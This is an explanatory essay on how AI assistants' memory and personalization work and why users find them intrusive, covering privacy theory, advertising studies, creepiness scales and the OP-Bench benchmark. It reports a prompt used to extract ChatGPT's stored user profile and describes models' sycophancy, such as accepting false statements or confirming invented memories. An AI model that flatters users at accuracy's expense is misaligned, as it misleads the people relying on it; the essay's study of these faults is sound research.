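# When personalization by AI assistants feels intrusive or manipulative

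## How an assistant comes to know its user, and how reactions are measured

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are chat programs that run on large language models, which generate text in response to text. An assistant personalizes its replies when it changes them based on what it knows or infers about the user. It may use the person's name, bring up a conversation from months ago, guess at a job or an illness, or imitate the user's writing style. Many people find this convenient, but others find it creepy, as some ChatGPT users did in 2025 when the assistant began using their names unasked. A few suspect that the familiarity is meant to manipulate them.

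Discussions of personalization often conflate whether it makes people distrust the assistant with whether it changes what they believe or do. A person can be put off by a reply that doesn't influence them, or swayed by one that seemed ordinary.

### From stored data to a reply

Chatting with a user does not change a language model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Information about a particular user therefore has to reach the model through its context, the material (mostly text) that it processes to produce the next reply.

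When a user sends a question, the assistant's software assembles the context for the model, beginning with the company's standing instructions. It can then add account details, such as the user's name, and custom instructions, which the user writes once to apply to every chat. It may also add saved memories, which are short notes. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives "Remember that I don't own a car" as an example of a request to store one. The software may also include a summary of earlier chats, or passages fetched from old conversations and from connected apps such as an email account. The model generates its reply from all of this together with the question, so a line about the user's home town can affect an answer on any subject, even one to which it is irrelevant.

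ChatGPT's earliest memory feature used a tool named "bio", which the programmer Simon Willison (2024) described in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. The model could use it to write down a note during a chat, and the software then placed the note in the context of later chats. Users could read the list of notes and delete items. In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on the whole history of a user's conversations. Willison (2025), in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, concluded that ChatGPT seemed to keep a detailed running summary of the user and insert it at the start of every new chat. He had assumed that the system searched old chats when a question called for it, until an investigation by Johann Rehberger persuaded him otherwise. The account of a running summary is a reconstruction from outside OpenAI, but it fits the background process that OpenAI later described,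 which goes through many conversations and condenses them.

Willison extracted the summary with a prompt, already in circulation, that asked ChatGPT to print everything under four headings, complete and verbatim. The "Assistant Response Preferences" section described him as liking theatrical personas (a dramatic pelican, a walrus with a Russian accent) but expecting practical content from them, and as habitually cross-checking figures. The section on past topics covered his programming languages and databases, and his attempts to estimate carbon footprints, including that of an orchestra on tour. "Helpful User Insights" placed him in Half Moon Bay, California, and described him as a keen birdwatcher and a cook who had tested prickly pear syrup. The last section, on metadata, listed his account name, phone model, local hour, account age in weeks and average message length. It also included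 ratings of his recent messages, with 25% classed as "good interaction quality" and 7% as bad.

Willison recognized himself in the profile that the model printed, down to the orchestra, so the model probably didn't invent all of it. The details are less reliable. After the security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted the profile in *What LLMs Know About Their Users* as a sign of "a whole new world of intimate surveillance", one of his readers tried the same prompt and got several wrong dates, one off by a year. Another reader reported in July 2025 that ChatGPT now refused the request.

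The summary visibly affected ChatGPT's responses. When Willison uploaded a photograph of a dog and asked for a pelican costume, ChatGPT also added a large "Half Moon Bay" sign to the background. He asked why, and ChatGPT replied that the sign matched the setting of the photo and that he had mentioned being in the town. Another time, he had to restart a test of whether a model could work out where a photograph was taken, because his earlier chats had revealed the answer. He was annoyed at losing control over what went into the context. The contents bothered him much less, and he conceded that the model had chosen well what to keep.

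### Memory in late 2026

ChatGPT now relies mainly on synthesized memory. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. It looks for personal context only when that seems likely to improve a reply. It may use the account name when relevant and add personal details to web searches, such as the user's diet when searching for restaurants.

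OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the mid-2026 announcement of the current system, illustrates the benefit with two replies to a user who asks what to buy to get automatic flash metering for "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a long generic checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it names the user's camera, housing and two flash units, recommends one trigger, and warns that probably no single trigger will work with both flashes. OpenAI chose the example to show its product at its best, but the second answer is better, and without memory the user would have had to type out a list of equipment to get it.

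Since August 2026, Claude has added to memory during a chat instead of summarizing the conversation afterwards, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. It stores the result as short files, sorted by topic, which the user can open and edit. Memory is on by default for individual accounts. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude leaves health, religion, politics and similar subjects out of memory unless the user opts in, and always leaves out some others, including criminal history and immigration status. On paid plans, Claude can also search old conversations, and each search is visible in the chat. Willison, who looked into this search feature later in 2025, liked being able to see when the assistant was searching his old conversations.

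Gemini potentially has the widest reach into a user's data, because Google already holds so much of it. Its Personal Intelligence feature can connect the assistant to Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, Search and Maps activity, and YouTube history. Google's Srinivasan Venkatachary (2026) notes in *Building Personal Intelligence* that one person's emails and photos can exceed the model's million-token context many times over (a token is a word or a piece of one). Google handles this with "context packing", in which the system searches the user's data for material relevant to the request and adds a selection to the context. If a user asks for restaurants near a hotel on an upcoming trip, Gemini might look up the booking in recent emails, then check past restaurant reservations to gauge the user's taste.

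Users must turn these connections on themselves. As of August 2026, Google's *Personal Intelligence* excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria from the rollout. Gemini can also import memories and whole chat histories from competing assistants, according to Google's *Make the switch*, so something a person told ChatGPT may come up in a Google product.

All three companies let users inspect what the assistant has stored. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* that in November 2026 Gemini gained a page that sorts remembered details under headings such as relationships, work and interests, and includes a history of changes. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's memory summary may omit details, and that the list of sources under a reply may not show every factor that shaped it. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this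 again" button makes it less likely to bring a subject up but leaves the original source in place, so ChatGPT may still have access to the information.

### What the user said and what the system concluded

An assistant's memory consists of facts or summaries from past conversations, which are stored and given to the model in later ones. An assistant can also infer things about the user that the user never stated. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a woman who asks an assistant to help her write a short email to her manager requesting sick leave. She has not described her position at work, her relationship with the manager, or her illness. A language model has learned enough about how offices work and how people write to their bosses to make a plausible guess at all three.

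The researchers' software first extracts facts from a user's messages, then combines them into claims about the user. In their example, a user wanted help with a sick-leave note, offered to send a client some documents that night, and woke up with a fever again. From these facts, the system concludes with 78% confidence that she may feel under pressure to work while ill. This shows what a model can conclude from someone's chat history when instructed to try, but it does not show that ChatGPT had drawn or stored the same conclusions.

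Users can check a remembered fact against what they recall saying, but they can't check an inference this way because they never stated it. The inference may be mistaken, or correct but unwelcome. Venkatachary gives the example of a receipt for heavy metal concert tickets, from which Gemini might conclude that the user loves heavy metal when the tickets were a birthday present for a brother.

Assistant products do not clearly separate what users have said from what the model has inferred. Willison's profile included his home town, which he had mentioned repeatedly, and his habit of cross-checking figures, which was a judgment about his behaviour. The same memory feature produced both. Switching memory off does not prevent inference, because a model can still draw new inferences from the current message.

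### One question, four replies

Suppose a user named Nadia types, "my laptop's 6 yrs old n the battery's dead lol, fix it or get a new one?" The table shows four possible replies, all with the same advice.

| Version | Reply | What the assistant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Replace the battery. It costs far less than a new laptop, and a six-year-old machine is fine for email and documents. | The question |
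| With her name | Nadia, replace the battery. It costs far less than a new laptop, and a six-year-old machine is fine for email and documents. | The name on her account |
| With a recalled fact | Replace the battery. You mentioned in March that you'd lost your job, and it costs far less than a new laptop. A six-year-old machine is fine for email and documents. | A stored memory |
| In her own tone | honestly just swap the battery lol. way cheaper than a new one n 6 yrs is fine for email and docs | The wording of her question |

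Nadia's name adds nothing to the case for a new battery. Her lost job does, because it makes the saving matter more. If the reply that mentions it persuades her when the plain one would not, the cause may be a better reason rather than pressure from the personal touch. That reply is also the most likely to make her wince. If she had never mentioned the job and the assistant had inferred the loss from her requests for help with a CV, the reply would have to begin differently to avoid claiming a conversation that never took place. The casual reply is an example of mirroring, which means matching a user's wording, tone, dialect, personality or opinions. It requires no stored data, so a privacy setting would not affect it.

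Researchers can measure several of Nadia's reactions to these replies. Perceived creepiness is unease at a system when a person can't tell what it knows, what it intends or what it will do next, and researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. Intrusiveness is the judgment that the system has entered a part of one's life where it does not belong. Trust questions cover whether the assistant seems competent, honest or well-meaning. Persuasion is a change in attitude or belief after a message. Experimenters measure it by comparing people's views before and after the message, or by comparing the views of people who received it with those of people who did not. Reliance means following the assistant's advice in a decision, so researchers record what people choose.

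These measures do not always agree. Nadia may find the remark about her job creepy but buy the battery anyway because the advice is sound. She may warm to the casual reply, rate the assistant as trustworthy, and order a new laptop. Or she may be nudged without noticing anything odd, which a creepiness questionnaire would miss. People can also have mixed reactions to a single piece of information, so Monteiro and colleagues had them rate each inference separately for the emotion it provoked, its relevance, its usefulness and its intrusiveness. A single scale would not have captured Willison's reaction to his profile, since he was both "deeply unhappy" about it and rather impressed by it.

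Companies' own tests of memory mostly measure how well a model uses what it knows about a person, rather than how that person reacts. According to OpenAI figures reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and its adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. A reply could score perfectly on both measures and still mention something the user would rather it had left out.

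There are four main views of what goes wrong when personalization makes people uneasy. The first is that the assistant has used information in a way that violates the norms of the setting where the person shared it. The second is that the problem is bad design, which could be avoided by bringing up personal facts only where they are relevant and giving users control over them. The third is that names, memories and a familiar tone are means of manipulation, which is influence that works by hidden or exploitative means instead of by giving reasons. The fourth, held by sceptics, is that tailoring a message to its recipient makes it only slightly more persuasive, and that the fear of tailoring is exaggerated.

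## The view that intrusion is information used against expectations

Nadia told the assistant about her lost job to get help with her CV, and she winced when it mentioned the job loss months later in advice about a laptop. Many privacy scholars would understand why. On their view, an assistant intrudes when it uses information in a way that the person had no reason to expect when sharing it, even if the information is harmless and the person gave it freely.

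### Privacy as appropriate flow

The best-known version of this view is contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, a flow of information breaches privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting where the person shared that information. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), Nissenbaum used the theory to explain why surveillance is wrong even in public places, where people have already let strangers see them.

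Her later restatement, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), rejects the common idea that privacy means secrecy. Tenants show landlords their finances and taxpayers report their earnings without giving up any privacy, because sharing this information is a normal part of renting and paying tax. But people feel betrayed when a friend repeats the details of their troubled marriage, even though the friend learned them honestly.

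A full description of an information flow specifies what Nissenbaum calls its five parameters: the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, such as consent, confidentiality, payment or a legal duty. Changing any one parameter can turn an ordinary flow into a breach. A street camera, for example, removes a condition of reciprocity even though, as defenders of such cameras point out, any passer-by could see the same things. You can look back at a passer-by, but not at whoever is watching the footage.

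The table applies the parameters to Nadia's job loss. The last column shows a hypothetical case in which the assistant's company sells the fact to a lender.

| Parameter | Help with a CV | Advice on a laptop | An ad for a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Nadia | Nadia | Nadia |
| Sender | Nadia | Nadia, through a stored memory | The assistant's company |
| Recipient | The assistant, as careers adviser | The assistant, as shopping adviser | A lender |
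| Type of information | Job loss | Job loss | Job loss |
| Transmission principle | She offers it to get help | The software stores it and retrieves it later | The lender pays for it |

The loan ad is the easy case because Nadia has never dealt with the lender, and she told the assistant about her job to find work, not to get loan offers. Users in a study by Monteiro and colleagues were also less comfortable with advertisers using inferences from their chats. They rated their comfort at 3.75 out of 5 when the AI platform used the inferences and 2.58 when advertisers did.

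The laptop advice is harder to condemn, because nobody new has learned anything. It can still count as a violation under the theory, since Nissenbaum identifies senders and recipients by their roles. A careers adviser and a shop assistant are normally two people, and Nadia would be startled if one had briefed the other. An AI assistant does both jobs, and the two stay separate only if its designers make them so. *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember* (Ireri, 2025) makes a similar point about relationships in general. The people in our lives each know us differently, and few know us across a lifetime, which limits how much influence any one of them can have. A general-purpose assistant with a long memory removes that limit.

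One could also add a sixth parameter for how the recipient uses the information. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has argued for this, noting that American health and financial privacy rules often refer to use, and Nissenbaum is "increasingly persuaded" that the theory may need it. This seems the more natural fix for assistants. Nadia objects that she shared the information for a different purpose, and with only five parameters, one can describe that objection only by treating a single program as several recipients.

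Nissenbaum also asks whether the norms for a set of facts are enough to govern what someone can infer from them. She retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison, in which a priest remarks at a party that the first person who ever confessed to him admitted to a murder. Another guest then greets the priest and mentions having been his first penitent. Anyone who hears both remarks now knows who the murderer is, although neither speaker has said so. Similarly, an assistant that has helped a user with a CV, a budget and a letter to a landlord could infer that the user is out of work, and the norms for those three requests may not cover that conclusion.

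Nissenbaum favours the established norm by default, but allows that a flow of information that breaks it can be justified. To judge this, one asks whose interests the new practice serves, which moral and political values it affects, and whether it helps or harms the purpose of the setting. In medicine, her example for purpose, patients who fear that their records will be shared may lie to their doctors or stay away, which harms their own health and other people's. Similarly, if Nadia learns that an assistant may bring up whatever she mentions in any later conversation, she may leave out the job loss next time and get worse advice about her CV. But the job loss was a good reason to choose the cheaper option, and she might have wanted the assistant to take it into account. Contextual integrity explains why the remark needs a justification, but doesn't settle whether it has one in this case.

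### Wanting the service and resenting the data collection

Business researchers studied the same tension from the seller's side. People value tailored services but object to the data collection those services need, a conflict known as the personalization-privacy paradox. *The Personalization Privacy Paradox* (2006), by Naveen Farag Awad and M. S. Krishnan, described a narrower version, based on a survey of more than 400 online consumers. Those who cared most about seeing what a company knew about them were also the least willing to let it profile them. A company that invested in openness would therefore be spending money on the customers least likely to sign up for personalization. Awad and Krishnan advised companies to concentrate on willing customers and accept that a privacy-sensitive minority would stay away.

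The survey compared different people, so it doesn't show that each person had mixed feelings. Some of the apparent paradox may come from averaging people who like personalization with people who don't. But many people seem to hold both attitudes at once, as Willison did when he read ChatGPT's profile of him.

In *A Theory of Creepy* (2014), the lawyers Omer Tene and Jules Polonetsky argued that technology feels creepy when it makes something possible before people have agreed on when it is acceptable. Most people know not to stare through a neighbour's open window, but fewer could say whether it is all right to look up the driving record of another parent in the school car pool, because until recently hardly anyone could do it. Creepy technology need not break a law or cause harm that a court would recognize. Tene and Polonetsky also thought the feeling was too subjective to serve as a rule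 for companies, since people disagree about what is creepy and their norms are still changing.

### Evidence from targeted advertising

Most of the evidence on unexpected uses of data comes from online advertising, which tracked people's browsing long before chatbots had memory. Ur, Leon and colleagues (2012), in *Smart, Useful, Scary, Creepy*, interviewed 48 people without technical backgrounds about ads chosen from their browsing history. The participants were surprised that browsing history was used this way. They couldn't accurately describe what data advertisers collected, and tended to overestimate how much. They also judged advertising companies by their other activities, so their opinion of a firm's tracking might depend on whether they liked its other products.

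These interviews support the view that surprise matters, though some of the unease evidently came from data collection that people only imagined. Interviews also can't show whether unease changes what people do, which would take experiments.

*Unraveling the Personalization Paradox* (2015), by Elizabeth Aguirre and colleagues, includes a field study on Facebook and data from a real campaign, where click-through rates fell sharply once an ad made people realize that a company had collected their information without consent. Three experiments then varied how closely an ad matched the participant and whether the company had gathered the data openly or covertly. People said they were more likely to click on the more personalized ad when the company had been open, but closer personalization didn't help and tended to put them off when the data had been gathered covertly. The researchers traced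 the difference to a feeling of vulnerability, which signals of trustworthiness could offset. The experiments measured intentions to click, which are weaker evidence than actual clicks, but the field data were consistent with their results.

The closest test of contextual integrity is *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (2019) by Tami Kim, Kate Barasz and Leslie John. They first asked consumers how acceptable they found various ways of targeting ads. The answers depended on whether the company had obtained the information on the same website or elsewhere, and whether the consumer had stated it or the company had inferred it. They then showed people the same ad with different explanations of why they were seeing it. According to their summary in *Harvard Business Review*, interest in buying was about 24% lower when the explanation revealed tracking on other websites, and 17% lower when it revealed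 an inference. Revealing an acceptable flow of information did not lower interest in this way. On a real shopping site for members of a loyalty programme, telling people that a recommendation was based on their own clicks on the site raised click-through by 11%.

These two distinctions suggest which uses of data by an assistant people will mind. Users probably won't mind much if the assistant uses a fact they typed into an earlier chat, since they stated it in the same product. They are more likely to mind if it uses a fact from their email or a guess about their finances. This prediction is only an extrapolation from ads.

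*Online Display Advertising* (2011), by Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker, used data from nearly 2,900 campaigns in which some web users, chosen at random, saw the advertiser's ad and others did not. Both groups then reported what they intended to buy. Ads that matched the subject of the website raised purchase intent, and so did obtrusive ads, such as those that popped up or played video. Ads that did both worked less well than ads that did only one. The difference was largest among people who declined to state their income and for products where privacy matters more, so Goldfarb and Tucker suspected that privacy concerns were responsible.

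Matching an ad to a website uses no personal data, however, so a car ad on a car website would look the same to every visitor. If people still reacted as though someone were targeting them, their resistance depended on how the ad seemed rather than on any actual flow of information. Annoyance might also explain part of the effect. Consumers interviewed by Moore, Moore and colleagues, in *Creepy Marketing*, described annoying marketing mainly by its tactics and creepy marketing by how it made them feel, which included a sense of being stalked. Some objections concern the content of the ad more than the data behind it. In *Do Not Embarrass* (2013), 50 Indian IT workers had strong concerns about tracking but also worried about ads with embarrassing content.

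In the experiments by Aguirre and by Kim and their colleagues, people resisted after they were shown where the data came from. Nadia's assistant reveals its source when it begins with "You mentioned in March". If it had used the same memory to choose the cheaper option without mentioning it, she would have had nothing to react to. Unexpected use of information can make people distrust and resist a message, but mostly when they notice that the information was used.

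### What people mean by "creepy"

In *On the nature of creepiness*, the psychologists McAndrew and Koehnke (2016) propose that creepiness is anxiety about whether there is something to fear, or about what kind of threat it might be, a theory that isn't about information. A mugger with a gun is terrifying, but few people would call him creepy, because his intentions are clear. When a person's intentions are unclear, running away would be rude if he is harmless and staying would be dangerous if he isn't, so people stay put and feel uneasy. McAndrew and Koehnke think this feeling evolved because it keeps people alert while they find out more.

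They tested the idea with an online survey of 1,341 people, about three-quarters of them women. Respondents imagined that a trusted friend had met someone creepy, and rated how likely the creepy person was to have shown each of 44 behaviours and traits. Watching the friend before approaching scored 4.55 out of 5, and asking for personal details about the friend's family scored 4.09. Respondents also agreed strongly (4.33) that creepy people make them uncomfortable because they can't predict what such people will do.

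Another result fits the theory less well. Respondents averaged 2.96, almost exactly neutral, when asked whether they usually understand a creepy person's intentions. McAndrew and Koehnke took this as support, but respondents should have disagreed if creepiness consists of uncertainty about intentions. The survey also recorded beliefs about creepy strangers, and no respondent was reacting to a machine.

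The theory does fit some reactions to assistants. When an assistant brings up something from March, the user may wonder what else it has kept and why it is mentioning this now. A clear explanation would fix the problem if it were only uncertainty, but might just confirm the offence if the assistant had broken a norm. The results from Kim and colleagues favour the norm explanation, since people became less interested in a product after learning exactly how the company had targeted them. But they may not have felt uncertain before the explanation, so the experiment doesn't rule out that uncertainty also causes unease.

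Researchers who want to measure creepiness in technology can use the Perceived Creepiness of Technology Scale, which Woźniak, Karolus and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Creepy Technology*. The team reviewed earlier research and held ten focus groups with 32 people, who tried out devices such as a sensor that shows muscle activity through electrodes on the skin. They wrote dozens of candidate statements, gave them to 209 people in an online survey, and kept the eight that worked best. The statements fall under three factors:

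- Implied malice is the impression that the system's makers mean harm or don't care about the user's values. It has two items, including "I think that the designer of this system had immoral intentions."
- Undesirability is the sense that the system is out of place. One of its three items is "The system looks bizarre to me."
- Unpredictability means not knowing what the system is for or what it will do. It also has three items, such as "I don't know what the purpose of the system is."

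People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the researchers reverse the scores of the two statements that describe a system as clear or expected. They multiply the malice score by 1.5 so that its two statements count as much as the three in each of the other factors. The total runs from 9 to 63. In a test with 100 people, a video of someone logging in to a computer with a keyboard scored 22.24 on average, and one of someone logging in with brain waves scored 35.12.

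Some of the items make little sense for a chatbot. One is about feeling uneasy "wearing this system in public", and another is about whether a system looks as expected, which a chat window nearly always does. The scale was also designed to measure first impressions, while an assistant with memory tends to become unsettling after months of use. No item covers personal information, so a high score can't show that misuse of information caused the unease, since a headset's ugly appearance could produce the same score.

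Two other scales come closer. Langer and König (2018), in *Introducing and Testing the Creepiness of Situation Scale (CRoSS)*, measured the creepiness of a whole situation instead of a device, in four studies with 882 Americans and Germans. Their scale combines uneasy feelings with uncertainty about how to act or judge. Phinnemore, Reza and colleagues (2023), in *Creepy Assistant*, made a seven-item scale for voice assistants such as Alexa. Its items cover whether the assistant collects too much data, behaves deceptively, breaks social norms or gives the user too little control. These items suit a chatbot well, but the scale is partly built on a view of what makes an assistant creepy, so someone who thinks an assistant collects too much data will score it as creepier by definition.

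### Habit, behaviour and choice

The most obvious objection to the view is that expectations change. If intrusion means using information against expectations, a company could make a practice stop being intrusive by repeating it until people expect it. There is some evidence that familiarity reduces unease. When Phinnemore and colleagues showed people a video of an ordinary voice assistant, those who had never used one gave it an average creepiness score of 26.00, against 21.92 among those who had. The comparison doesn't prove that use made people comfortable, because people who find voice assistants creepy are less likely to use them. Slate (2012) argued that the feeling is an unreliable warning, after listing things that people had called creepy, from holograms of dead musicians to software that guesses where its user is going.

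Defenders of the view can answer that an "expectation" can be either a prediction about what a company will do or a standard for what it ought to do. Experience changes predictions quickly, but someone who has learned to expect spam still has a right to object to it. Nissenbaum's theory concerns standards, and her test of interests, values and purposes is meant to keep a practice from becoming acceptable merely because it is common.

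Nissenbaum gives established norms the benefit of the doubt because they usually reflect a settled compromise between many interests, but she concedes that critics may call this naive, since powerful groups may have set the norms to suit themselves. With AI assistants, there is hardly any such compromise to defend. ChatGPT gained its first memory feature in 2024, and users have had little time to agree on what it may bring up. For practices with no real precedent, Nissenbaum skips the comparison with old norms and goes directly to interests, values and purposes. This is reasonable, but without a norm that everybody already accepts, two people could apply the theory carefully to Nadia's laptop and disagree.

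A second objection is that people say they care about privacy but keep using services they describe as creepy. Researchers call this the privacy paradox. (It differs from the personalization-privacy paradox, in which people want a service but object to the data collection it needs.) An economist might conclude that the concern isn't very deep. *Still Creepy After All These Years* (Seberger, Shklovski and colleagues, 2022) examined this by having 751 American adults read about an imaginary app that identifies songs. In one version, the app turned out to be using location data. In another, it posted the user's listening history on social media, where colleagues and family could see it. In a third, it announced a nearby concert by an artist the user had only talked about at home, without explaining how it got this information.

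People who felt more discomfort were generally less willing to keep using the app. But in the ambiguous concert case, discomfort was apparently not enough to put people off if they thought real apps behave this way. Seberger and colleagues concluded that discomfort has become a normal part of using apps. Participants were imagining an app and had nothing to lose by saying they would delete it, so real users may be even more tolerant.

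Several explanations of the gap take the concern seriously. The legal scholar Daniel Solove, whose argument Seberger and colleagues summarize, calls the paradox a myth because a decision to install one app in one situation is little evidence of how much a person values privacy in general. People may also have given up because they see no realistic way to protect themselves. And people can find an app both creepy and worth having. In the data that Woźniak and colleagues used to validate their scale, creepiness had almost no correlation with how useful people thought a technology was (0.03), but a moderate negative one with their intention to use it (−0.42). It is therefore hard to tell from continued use whether a person is comfortable, or from a complaint whether they will leave.

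A third objection to applying the advertising studies to assistants is that people open an assistant because they want help, whereas nobody asks for banner ads, which are meant to sell something. Users type in the facts themselves, and the assistant remembers those facts to give better answers. A customer who goes back to the same hairdresser expects to be remembered. On this view, the studies overstate how much people will mind being remembered, and those who do mind can turn memory off or go elsewhere.

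Someone who chooses a service hasn't agreed to everything it does later, though. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), Nissenbaum argues that consent fails as a safeguard because it assumes people can understand all the relevant facts when they agree. Clearer privacy policies wouldn't change this. Nadia could have read every word of the terms before asking for help with her CV and still not have foreseen the laptop. The hairdresser comparison is also less reassuring than it looks, since a hairdresser has one role and hasn't read the customer's email.

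The difference between ads and assistants is also shrinking. Monteiro and colleagues note that OpenAI has introduced ads in ChatGPT that are personalized using the conversation. A user who was happy to explain a money problem to a helpful program may feel differently once the same program has advertisers. Even so, the experiments on ads don't show how people respond to an assistant that recalls something to help them, which has to be studied with assistants themselves.

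The view also explains reactions to some kinds of personalization better than others. It works well for recalled facts and inferences, where information from one setting appears in another. It explains less about reactions to names, since users typically give a name when they open an account, much as they give one to a shop that later uses it in a marketing email. It explains almost nothing about reactions to mirroring. The reply that told Nadia to "just swap the battery lol" used only the sentence she had just typed. No information left its setting, so if she found the reply creepy, she must have been objecting to something else.

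## The view that bad design is at fault, and that relevance and control can cure it

A product designer might say that the assistant overdid its imitation of Nadia's style, and see no privacy issue. On this view, people want tailored help and object only when the tailoring is clumsy, irrelevant or outside their control. A well-designed assistant would use personal facts only where they improve an answer, and would let users see, correct and delete what it has stored.

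Personalization can be helpful. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Google's Josh Woodward (2026), who runs the Gemini app, describes queuing at a tyre shop without knowing his minivan's tyre size. Gemini found the size, which any chatbot could have done. It also suggested all-weather tyres because Google Photos held pictures of family road trips to Oklahoma, and it read his licence plate off another photo before he reached the counter. A launch announcement naturally shows the product at its best, but someone in that queue would probably be grateful for the help.

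### What Google admits can go wrong

Google is fairly frank about the faults. Venkatachary uses the term "tunnel vision" for Gemini's tendency to rely too heavily on something it has inferred about the user. A person who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary full of them. Someone training for a marathon asks what socks to buy, and Gemini suggests only running socks. Both are cases of over-personalization, which means using personal information too often or where the request does not call for it.

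Other faults come from stale or misread information. Gemini might suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left, or recommend the sequel to a book the user returned the next day. Woodward gives the example of a parent who doesn't care for golf but has hundreds of photos from a golf course because their son plays.

Google's remedy for most of these problems is to give users control. They can correct Gemini in the chat, ask what information it used, regenerate a reply without personalization or open a temporary chat. But corrections don't always last. Venkatachary concedes that a user who says "I don't usually eat steak" may get a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

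Defaults matter too. Users must connect Gmail and Photos themselves, but Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* reports that a separate setting, which lets Gemini draw on past chats, is on by default even for people who answer "Not now". A reviewer in Tom's Guide's *I turned off Gemini Personal Intelligence for a week* had been wording prompts carefully to avoid triggering an old memory, and found the answers cleaner without the feature. This is only one person's impression, but it fits the design view, since the reviewer disliked the irrelevant details and the work of managing them, and preferred custom instructions, where the user decides what the assistant knows.

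### What users want and what they get

If the design view is right, people should want tailoring for some requests and not for others. In *Personalization in Practice*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues surveyed 1,200 Americans, half of them Black and half White. Each person read 20 requests from a set of 60 and said whether a chatbot should tailor its answer automatically, using what it already knew or had inferred. Support for tailoring was highest for "What should I make for dinner tonight?", at 66%, followed by a question about strengths and weaknesses in a job interview, at 63%. Two questions about Python code came last, at 21%.

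The pattern makes sense, since a factorial function is the same for everyone. But a third of people didn't want tailoring even for dinner, and a fifth wanted it for code, so no rule based on the topic alone would suit everybody. Participants couldn't easily write a better rule either. When the researchers asked them to instruct a chatbot on what to personalize, 22% wanted it not to personalize work topics and 9% wanted it to personalize only those. Many instructions were too vague to follow, such as "Personalize where a unique response is required".

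In a field study in spring 2025, another 800 people pasted 13 standard questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts, with personalization switched on, and sent back the answers. Seven of the questions matched the survey. Wang and colleagues concluded that both chatbots generally personalized more than people wanted, but too little on cuisines and dating apps.

This conclusion rests on a rough measure. The researchers counted a recommendation as personalized if it fell outside the five most common answers to that question. Language models vary their answers even when nothing about the user has changed, so some of the recommendations counted as personalized were probably due to chance. The share of unusual recommendations also differs in kind from the share of people who want tailoring, so comparing the two shows only roughly whether users got too much personalization.

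Some of the misses are obvious without any such measure. ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of 387 people. It recommended Grindr, a dating app used mainly by queer men, to 60 people, two of whom identified as queer men. Bad guesses like the Grindr recommendations are a design fault, and many people would rather the assistant did not guess their sexual orientation at all.

Better guesses would not satisfy everyone either. Black participants worried more than White participants about getting generic answers (6.2 versus 4.8 on a ten-point scale) and about getting stereotyped ones (6.4 versus 3.6). Wang, Beeghly and colleagues describe this as a trap in *Personalization Double Binds*, another paper on the same studies. Users risk being stereotyped if they let the chatbot take their race into account, but may get answers written for someone else if they don't.

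Support for personalization also fell during the field study. After looking through their stored memories, 91% of the ChatGPT users said they would use memory in future. By the end of the study, after seeing the personalized answers, only 26% wanted to keep personalization on. Among Gemini users the figure fell from 92% to 27%. A critic of personalization could take this as proof that people dislike it once they notice it, while a designer could answer that they had rejected the clumsy version available in early 2025. The study can't show which is right because it had no comparison group that went through the same questions without personalization. Spending a session on questions about loans, housing and one's own data might also make anyone warier.

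### OP-Bench: what happens when a model gets a memory

Real accounts differ in too many ways to show what memory itself does to an assistant's answers. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, isolated its effect by putting the same questions to language models with and without a memory system. They started from LoCoMo, a research dataset of long conversations spread over many sessions. Treating one speaker in each conversation as the user, they had a language model draw up profiles of 20 users and write questions designed to provoke over-personalization. Human reviewers checked the resulting 1,700 items, which test for three faults:

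- Irrelevance (418 items) means bringing in personal facts that the question doesn't call for. In most of these items the subject has nothing to do with the user's interests, as when a keen cook asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. In 100 "baiting" items, the question sounds related to the user's life but isn't about it.
- Repetition (882 items) means falling back on the same facts about the user in reply to different questions.
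- Sycophancy (400 items) means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or fair judgment. The model might accept a false statement, take the user's side in a moral dispute regardless of the details, or confirm a "memory" of something that never came up.

A language model graded the answers for irrelevance and sycophancy. To measure repetition, the researchers converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of replies, which here runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). The repetition score is 1 minus the average similarity. On all three tests, a higher score means less over-personalization.

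Hu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and three sizes of Qwen3. GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024 and the others from 2025, and by December 2026 none was among the strongest models available. They combined each model with four memory systems. The simplest looks up old passages that resemble the question, while the others summarize conversations and build a profile of the user.

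Adding memory lowered the overall score by 26.2% to 61.1%, depending on the combination of model and memory system. GPT-4o-mini scored 83.10 out of 100 without memory, 55.96 with the simple lookup and 40.46 with MemU, one of the systems that write summaries. More elaborate systems tended to do worse. MEMOS gave the most correct answers on LoCoMo's own recall test (78%, against 49% for the simple lookup), but it was among the worst at leaving memories out of answers that didn't need them.

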